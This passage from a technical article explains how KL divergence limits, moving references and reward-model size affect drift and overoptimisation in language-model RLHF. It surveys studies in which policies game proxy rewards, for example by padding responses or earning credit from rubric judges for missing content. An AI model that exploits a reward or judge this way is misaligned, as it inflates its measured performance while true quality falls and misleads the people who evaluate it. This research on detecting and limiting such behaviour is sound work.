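½ (Σ Δ_i)ᵀ F (Σ Δ_i) = Σ_i ½ Δ_iᵀFΔ_i + Σ_{i<j} Δ_iᵀFΔ_j

The first sum is the cost of the individual updates. The second depends on how well each pair of updates lines up. If every update costs δ and the average cosine between pairs is c (with angles measured using F), then

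total KL ≈ Nδ × [ 1 + (N − 1)c ]

Suppose there are 100 updates of 0.01 nats each, now measured over whole responses. The total is 100 nats if they all point the same way (c = 1), 10.9 nats if their average cosine is only 0.1, and 1 nat if they are uncorrelated (c = 0). Updates that undo one another can bring the total back towards zero.

In this approximation, N updates of up to δ each can produce a total divergence of at most N²δ. To be sure of staying within 10 nats, a developer could therefore allow only 31 updates of 0.01 nats each. A per-update limit guarantees a limit on the total only if the number of updates is also limited, and that guarantee is very conservative.

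The approximation gets worse as the policy moves away. If a prompt has two equally likely responses and the reward always favours the first, TRPO's first update, with a KL limit of δ = 0.01, raises that response's probability from 0.50 to 0.57. After ten updates, the probability is 0.98.

| Updates | N²δ (nats) | Actual divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
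| 5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The true figure ends up lower because it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Any such ceiling is far higher for long free text.

Gao and colleagues found that in PPO runs without a KL penalty, a language model's divergence from its initial policy grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Under the formula above, updates that share a direction produce this growth, whereas uncorrelated updates of equal size would produce growth proportional to the number of steps. Even a weak shared direction is enough, since with an average cosine of 0.01 between updates, the second sum overtakes the first after about 100 updates. Updates that grew larger during training could also make the divergence accelerate, so the acceleration alone does not prove that the updates shared a direction.

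If every update pursues the same reward, we would expect the updates to share a direction. Near the reference, the exponential tilt's divergence is proportional to λ², so if training raises λ at a steady rate, the divergence grows with the square of time. Gao and colleagues add that PPO's pull towards a recent policy makes this growth much slower when the implementation is well tuned.

### When the reference moves

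Some methods keep a KL penalty but replace the reference policy from time to time. In theory, this removes the cap on total drift. With a penalty β, each stage of training that converges tilts its reference by a further 1/β, so after i stages the policy is the original reference tilted with λ = i/β. In the earlier example with four responses and β = 1, the divergences are as follows.

| Stage | λ | From the latest reference (nats) | From the original reference (nats) |
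|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 2.37 |

The divergence from the latest reference shrinks while the total divergence rises. Even the sum of the three readings, 0.99 nats, is less than half the true total. A hard cap has the same weakness, because after each reset the model can diverge by up to K again.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that keeping the reference fixed and lowering the penalty to β/i in stage i could reach the same optimum as resetting the reference. In its experiments, this schedule beat a constant β but did worse than resets. The paper attributes the gap to resets keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has so far been reliable, which a weaker penalty does not do. The two methods share an optimum only if every stage converges, so the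 gap may also reflect how close each run came to converging.

Resets have a more practical purpose in long reasoning runs. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The KL penalty was very small (β = 0.0001), but the team observed that the KL term could still dominate the loss and shrink the updates. When validation scores fell or levelled off, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser.

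Validation scores became unstable and worsened towards the end of the first run. After a reset, a second run with the same settings improved them. Restarting the optimiser could explain some of that recovery, and later stages also changed the data, the reward and the context length. The final gains, including 14.7% on mathematics benchmarks, are therefore the result of the whole training procedure.

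*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, advises more caution. It describes runs in which the reward and the divergence from the reference keep rising while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Its preferred remedy is to keep the original reference and either strengthen the penalty or stop earlier, because a refreshed reference no longer ties the policy to the base model's abilities.

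Moving references have also helped methods that learn directly from preference data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, but its loss still includes a reference policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated that reference in two ways. A soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the current policy's at every step, and a hard update replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps.

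They measured total drift as divergence from the original supervised model. On a dialogue task, GPT-4 scored responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. At low divergence, policies trained with fixed and moving references scored about equally well. At higher divergence, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference, while the moving-reference policies diverged further and reached higher scores. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not produce equally good policies.

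The benefit depended on the pace of the updates. In summarisation, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by copying the policy every 64 steps won 30% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 60%. Copying it every 512 steps raised the wins to 47% and cut the losses to 42%. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with soft updates lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summarisation. The gains were larger on AlpacaEval 2, a general benchmark, where a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to more than 27% with either kind of update.

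### Pulling towards both policies at once

Standard RLHF with PPO already combines two limits, since clipping holds the policy near its recent version and a KL penalty holds it near the initial one. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that this confines the policy to the overlap between two regions, which shrinks as training proceeds. They replace the two limits with a single weighted penalty:

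β × [ α KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

Here π_0 is the initial policy and π_t is the current one. He and colleagues prove that this equals an ordinary KL penalty measured from a blend of the two policies, proportional to π_0^α × π_t^(1−α).

Their formula for the best update also shows what happens to the total. If the reward stays on a fixed scale and each update reaches its optimum, every policy in the sequence is a tilt of π_0, with

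λ_{t+1} = (1 − α) λ_t + 1/β

λ settles at 1/(αβ), the same value as under a penalty of αβ on divergence from the initial policy alone. With β = 1 and α = 0.5 in the four-response example, λ goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2, where the total divergence is 1.65 nats. A small pull towards the initial policy is therefore enough to keep the total finite. With α = 0, λ keeps rising by 1/β at every update. This matches real runs only roughly, because He and colleagues rescale the advantages in each batch.

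Lowering α improved performance but made responses longer. At α = 0, the policy began to exploit the reward by writing needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked an end-of-sequence token.

On a helpfulness task, ordinary PPO beat the initial model in 81% of comparisons. PPO with both penalties did so in 88%, or 90% with clipping as well. But for a given β, adding the second penalty lowers the weight on staying near the initial model from β to αβ, so some of the gain could come from more drift. He et al. also developed a simpler algorithm, DAR, which earned more reward than competing algorithms for the same amount of KL. For DAR, they measured KL from the blended reference, which moves with the policy, so the comparison does not show how far DAR moved from the initial model.

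## How much divergence do trained policies spend?

Trained policies do not always use all the divergence a limit allows. Reported divergences in reinforcement learning range from 0.4 to 250 nats, depending on the limit, the reward and the length of the responses. Policies trained on a learned reward model tend to keep moving away from the reference for as long as training continues, while those trained on verifiable rewards often stay fairly close to it even without a KL penalty.

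### Runs with a target

Lambert notes that a controller usually brings the final divergence close to its target, even across runs with different random seeds. The reward a policy earns at that divergence is therefore more informative. Ziegler and colleagues measured this on a small model with a reward they knew exactly, the score from a classifier that rates text as positive or negative. They estimated the reward of the best policy, the exponential tilt, by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, the trained policy earned clearly less reward than the tilt at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of this gap, which shows that weak optimisation had caused much of it.

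At larger divergences the trained policies earned still more reward, but estimating the optimum became impractical because the reweighting takes roughly e^KL samples per prompt, or about 22,000 at 10 nats.

Controllers can also let a policy overshoot its target, because they change β gradually and the policy's divergence can grow much faster. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run whose controller started at β = 0.05 began to lose reward partway through training. The researchers attributed this to the policy's distance from the original model, which had made the penalty large enough to outweigh the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a far higher divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* also describes an adaptive controller, with β starting between 0.2 and 0.4, but the researchers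 still needed their rule of discarding runs that ended with a divergence above 20.

We can test whether a KL limit is binding by loosening it and seeing whether the reward rises. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes such a test on a task that rewarded positive sentiment. Raising the KL target increased the reward and made the text less fluent, so the lower target had been limiting the reward. With an infinite target, the model wrote stock phrases such as "worth watching" regardless of context.

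### Runs with a fixed penalty

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) tested different fixed values of the penalty coefficient β on a summarisation task and a dialogue task. The final reward did not rise steadily with the final divergence, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

Divergence depends even more on the task. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models with GRPO on three tasks, always with β = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. The divergences were between 0.4 and 4.1 nats on general-knowledge questions and instruction following. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number, they were 34.9 and 70.6 nats. These figures are estimates from 100 examples of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite direction from the usual penalty.

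The theory puts a ceiling on these figures. For the exponential tilt, the divergences in the two directions have a simple sum:

KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_λ) = (gain in expected reward) / β

With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL divergence can't exceed 20 nats in either direction. With groups of five responses, as here, GRPO's rescaling can multiply the reward gap between right and wrong responses by up to 2.5, which raises the ceiling to 50 nats. The Llama model's 70.6 nats on Countdown is above even that, so unless the estimate was far off, training probably moved this policy further than its objective justified.

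The same β can also have different effects in different implementations. In PPO, the penalty's pull on a response is proportional to log(π/π_ref). *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO replaces this with 1 − π_ref/π. If a response has become 148 times as likely as under the reference policy, PPO's expression gives 5 and GRPO's gives 0.99, so GRPO pulls it back only a fifth as hard. If a response has become 148 times rarer, the values are −5 and −147, so GRPO pulls it back about 29 times as hard.

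### Runs with no penalty

Policies trained hard against a learned reward model can move very far from where they started. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisation policies to different degrees, and one reached a KL divergence of 250.

The reward can keep rising over much of this distance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, as the tilt predicts when λ is small. Under that relation, the reward gained from one more nat halves each time the divergence quadruples but stays above zero. A policy that follows the relation would therefore gain from using its whole KL budget, as long as the budget falls within that range.

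Some recipes train on verifiable rewards without a KL penalty. One is DAPO (2025), which, according to Liu and colleagues, suggested removing the KL term to improve performance. The success of these recipes shows that training can work without a penalty, but the policy may still have moved far from where it started.

A public run on OLMo-2-7B gives more direct evidence. Its developers trained the base model with GRPO for about a million episodes with no KL penalty (β = 0). Lambert's lecture shows that the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated, while the reward kept climbing. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs against a learned reward model, by contrast, the divergence kept accelerating.

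The OLMo policy could still gain reward when its divergence stopped rising steadily. A policy that is not yet on the tilt can gain reward at the same divergence, because training can replace changes that don't raise reward with changes that do. Divergence could also have risen on some prompts and fallen on others, which the average over prompts would not show. The two curves alone do not show which of these happened.

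### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared

Models trained by reinforcement learning also tend to stay closer to their starting point than models trained on another model's answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, written either with or without its long "thinking" mode. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers.

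The table compares reinforcement learning with the supervised model trained on solutions without thinking. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Model | KL on MATH-500 | Accuracy on MATH-500 | KL on IFEval | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 60.4% | – | 69.2% |
| Supervised | 0.372 | 77.2% | 0.283 | 41.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 70.0% |

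The model trained by reinforcement learning improved more at mathematics than the supervised model did, with less than a quarter of the divergence. On instruction following, where little in its training favored a change, its divergence was about a fifteenth of the supervised model's.

These figures are per token, so the totals for whole responses are much larger. At 0.084 nats per token, a 1,000-token solution would be 84 nats from the base model, well above the targets in early RLHF. GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, so this comparison cannot show how close the policy would have stayed without one.

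### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the comparison with no KL penalty. They argue that on-policy training, in which a model learns from responses it has just written, favours solutions close to the starting model.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 9% of the time, correct answer B 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Most of the correct answers sampled during reinforcement learning are A, so training mostly reinforces A. If training keeps the two answers in proportion, the model ends with 90% A and 10% B, at a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the original model. If a supervised dataset contains only B, a model that learns to copy it is also always right, but its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

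For right-or-wrong rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues treat each update as two steps. The first samples from the current policy and keeps only the correct responses, which gives the always-correct distribution closest to that policy. The second moves the network towards that distribution. They prove that repeating these steps leads to the closest always-correct policy the network can represent, assuming that the network's possible policies form an exponential family and that each fit is nearly exact. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the first condition. Ordinary gradient steps can also favour the more common correct answer, although in the example even always answering A would take only 2.4 nats.

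The team trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared performance on the new task with performance on unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened the older ones.

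To find the cause, researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two were on-policy, meaning they learned from the model's own responses, and two learned from fixed data. One method in each pair also used wrong answers as negative examples. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with much less divergence than the methods trained on fixed data. Negative examples made little difference.

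The team also built a small image-classification task on which they could train a network to convergence. The network had to classify digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. Across hundreds of runs, a quadratic function of the divergence on this task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, classifying clothes, compared with 71% in the language-model experiments.

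Supervised fine-tuning did best, and forgot less than reinforcement learning, when its labels came from the perfect-scoring distribution closest to the original network. This suggests that forgetting depends on the final policy rather than on the algorithm that produced it.

The proof concerns KL(π ‖ π_ref), but the forgetting results use the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is infinite for a policy that never gives the wrong answers its reference sometimes gave. The difference mattered little in the image task, where KL(π ‖ π_ref) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

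### What a second group found

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data but found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from either the starting model or a larger one. Each cell below gives the divergence in nats, followed by the average drop in accuracy on other tasks in percentage points.

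| Model | Training | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Supervised, own responses | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Supervised, larger model's responses | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |
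| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Supervised, own responses | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Supervised, larger model's responses | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence for each model and task, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Llama diverged by 70.6 nats on Countdown without forgetting anything, while Qwen diverged by 3.0 nats on general knowledge and lost 14 points. Some of the scatter may come from combining tasks with responses of very different lengths.

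The models trained on their own responses are harder for the theory to explain. Their training data came from the filtered model, the starting model restricted to correct responses, which is the nearby solution that RL's Razor says on-policy training should approach. They still diverged far more than the GRPO models. Their training set had at most five responses per prompt, and both passes used the same ones, so the models may have learned the particular wording of those responses. When Chen and colleagues drew new responses at the start of each pass, the models forgot little or nothing.

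Chen and colleagues also trained GRPO without the KL penalty (β = 0). The models learned and forgot roughly as much as with β = 0.05, except for the Llama models on instruction following. The penalty was therefore not the main reason that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities. In their simulations, policies trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the starting policy did, which suggests that this protection has a limit.

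### When does a limit bind?

The boundary proof implies that a cap binds only while there is more reward to gain. There nearly always is with a learned reward model, but often not with a checker. Once every response to a prompt is correct, GRPO also gets no reward gradient from that prompt, because it scores each response relative to the others in its group and they all have the same reward.

This explanation reconciles the boundary proof with runs that stay close to the reference, but the experiments did not test it directly. They measured final divergence, reward and forgetting, but rarely how much reward another nat of divergence would have added. The nearest test for verifiable rewards is Chen and colleagues' comparison of β = 0.05 with β = 0. Removing the penalty usually improved accuracy only a little, as one would expect if the penalty had not been constraining the policy. However,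 they report divergence only for the runs with the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on large language models takes too much compute to run easily to convergence, so some of the low divergence figures may reflect short training.

A policy can also leave divergence unused because it never produces a response that earns reward. When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO gets no learning signal from the rewards, just as when every response is right. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy could solve it every time at a divergence of 13.8 nats, but training may never sample a correct response.

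## How does true quality change as divergence grows?

As a policy moves away from its reference, true quality usually rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of this curve and fitted formulas to it. The formulas give the divergence at which gold reward, their stand-in for true quality, peaks. A KL budget would ideally stop the policy there.

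### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. To label each pair of responses, the team scored both with the 6-billion-parameter gold model and always marked the higher-scoring one as better. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs and tested them on the rest. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team also trained two smaller ones, but left them out because they barely beat chance.

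The team then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the resulting responses with both models. They shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

The experiment resembles real training only if the gold model is much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the set-up, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates this gap.

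### Two formulas and their peaks

The curves are simplest when plotted against d = √KL. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how steeply the gain rises, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is a fitted coefficient and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

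The gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e ≈ 2.72, which is a divergence of d² ≈ 7.4 nats. The gold reward there is 1.36. It falls to 0.98 at 25 nats, and at 55 nats the policy is no better than at the start.

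The curve is fairly flat near its peak. If a policy stops at c times the best d, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that it gets c(1 − log c) of the maximum gain, whatever the coefficients are. A policy with twice the ideal divergence (c = √2) therefore loses 8% of the gain, and one with half loses 5%. The best-of-n curve is less flat, and a policy with twice the ideal divergence loses 17%.

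In practice, though, best-of-n rarely gets far past its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, true quality peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The whole gain would be lost only at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), before running the experiment out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from low divergences to higher ones, but this is weaker evidence because the team had already seen the full curves when they chose it.

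That formula can't hold at very small divergences, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but makes the extrapolation much worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), needs a third coefficient, and γ was small in the best fits, so the formula behaves almost like the logarithmic one. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

These curves average over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold reward was 0.48. The proxy's top choice out of 100 was about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. Its top choice out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the correct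 answer, so the gold model makes mistakes too.

### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, true quality peaks higher and at a greater divergence. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as size increased, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

Since the peak depends on exp(α/β), a modest fall in β moves it to a much larger divergence. The table uses the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1 and invented values of β.

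| β | Divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Divergence at which the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.17 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

This sensitivity also makes the peak hard to predict. If the true β is 0.4 and a developer estimates 0.5, they will predict the peak at little more than a third of the divergence where it actually occurs.

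More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced the decline, though the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved results, but going over 2,000 four times did not. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, however they had reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this.

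Policy size mattered surprisingly little. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. One might have expected the larger policy to find the proxy's flaws sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that, if fine-tuning works like Bayesian inference, a larger policy may simply be a better prior. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the finding rests on only two policy sizes.

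### Why quality rises with the square root

Gao and colleagues explain the curve with two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, so selecting for high proxy reward partly selects for high noise.

Let X be the gold reward, Z independent noise, and X̂ = X + Z the proxy. If X and Z are normally distributed, then

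E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, the fraction is one half. A response whose proxy reward is 2 above average then has an expected gold reward only 1 above average.

The exponential tilt connects this to divergence. If the proxy reward is normal with variance s², tilting by λ raises its mean by λs² and costs λ²s²/2 nats. The proxy reward therefore rises by √2 × s × d, and the gold reward gets its fraction of that:

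gold gain = √2 × Var(X) / √(Var(X) + Var(Z)) × d

This is a straight line in d, like the first term of both formulas, and its slope corresponds to α. When the gold reward has variance 1, the slope is 1.41 without noise and 1 with noise of the same variance.

No proxy could do better than the noiseless slope in this model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if gold rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the reference gains at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Real rewards are only roughly normal. On four prompts the team examined, the gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side.

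### Why it then falls

The fraction in the regression formula is always positive, so expected gold reward rises with proxy reward. Noise of this kind can make the expected gain in gold reward smaller than the gain in proxy reward but cannot make it negative.

The same holds for the exponential tilt even when the distributions aren't normal. The tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(λX) × exp(λZ), which leaves X and Z independent. The covariance between gold and proxy reward then equals the variance of X, which is never negative, so gold reward can't fall as λ grows. The argument fails if the rewards have such heavy tails that the tilt doesn't exist. Otherwise, gold reward can fall only if the errors depend on what kind of response the policy gives.

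Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. A proxy learns which features go with quality in its training data, but optimisation then pushes the policy towards responses unlike that data, where those features may no longer go with quality. They interpret the fitted β mainly as a measure of this effect. Since β falls as the proxy gets larger, this suggests that larger reward models are more robust.

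*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple model of how such errors produce a peak. Suppose the proxy scores correct answers higher on average (μ_c > μ_w), but its scores for wrong answers are more spread out (σ_w > σ_c). The highest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). With few samples, the best correct answer tends to win because of its higher mean. With many, the best wrong answer catches up, at around

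n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.3, the wrong answers catch up at roughly n = 260, or 4.6 nats, by this formula. Accuracy may peak at a somewhat different n.

Experiments also suggest that divergence itself does not cause the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a KL penalty with a method that restricts the policy to the kinds of response for which the proxy is valid. With the penalty, gold reward rose reliably only near the starting policy, while the other method avoided overoptimisation even at larger divergences. If divergence alone caused the decline, both methods should have failed at about the same divergence.

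A proxy's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the proxy is on high-quality responses, because good optimisation moves the policy towards them.

### The same curve without a reward model

Quality also peaks and then declines with DPO and similar methods, even though they have no separate proxy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method. Instead of using a gold reward, they measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

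With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. Models with a loose limit often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as they kept moving away from the reference. IPO was less prone to this than the other two.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as √KL grows, but they don't show which formula is right.

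The decline is possible because very different policies can fit the same preference pairs equally well. DPO treats the log ratio between policy and reference as a reward, and its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses, where one labeller prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever the first two responses have equal probabilities. This is true of a policy that splits its answers evenly between them, and also of one that always gives the third response, which neither labeller judged.

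Model size had a large effect. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion model trained with IPO barely declined. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, because in DPO one network serves as both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model. Within a given model size, how accurately the implicit reward ranked the preference pairs had little relation to the win rate.

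### Retraining the reward model

If the proxy fails because the policy has left its training data, then new labels on the policy's latest responses should help. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate by how much. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, and that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The total gain is then

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

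so retraining adds βd log k. In the earlier example, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 3.24.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a 410-million-parameter policy. Their proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and their gold model had 7 billion. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. With retrained proxies, it stayed positive even at high divergence, especially when each new proxy learned from all the comparisons collected so far. Improvements largely levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

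The results do not fit the formula's assumptions very well. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable approach, because the distances did not accumulate. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. A better reward model does not easily repair a policy that has already overoptimised.

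### Newer models and stronger judges

Many recent systems replace the reward model's single number with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. True quality still peaks and then declines. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions and tested on a different set. Its gold score rose to 31.2% at around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

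*MetaRubric* (2026) used stronger judges for evaluation than for training. GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini graded an 8-billion-parameter model's health answers during training, and a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded its answers afterwards. A criterion counted as met only if all three panel judges agreed. Training reward rose while the panel's scores declined, partly because the training judges sometimes gave credit for information that was entirely missing from the answer.

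A stronger judge during training helps with this kind of error but not with gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained model beat its starting point when frontier models graded with the rubric, but lost when frontier models compared the answers without a rubric. The trained model had improved on the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out, such as factual precision and relevance.

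In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a policy to write short stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and the proxies were smaller judges that chose the better of two stories. They repeatedly generated pairs of stories from the current policy and trained it with DPO on the proxies' choices. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under the proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its rating under the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a drop of 302 points means the gold judge would pick the earlier policy's story over the later one's about 85% of the time.

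Other runs in the same study didn't decline this way. Among five penalty strengths, the weakest gave the highest gold rating, so those policies had probably not gone far enough to reach a peak. Under judges that gave a verdict immediately, larger policies also reached higher gold ratings. Under judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of training. This suggests that larger policies exploit some judges sooner, but the study compares policies by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues compared peaks by divergence, so both findings can be true.

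The study fits less well with Gao and colleagues' suspicion that held-out loss predicts robustness. The judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight comparisons they produced policies with lower peak gold scores. However, the gold judge also answers without reasoning, and may share some preferences with the proxies that answer immediately. A different judge preferred stories from the policies trained by the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle much.

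### How far to trust the formulas

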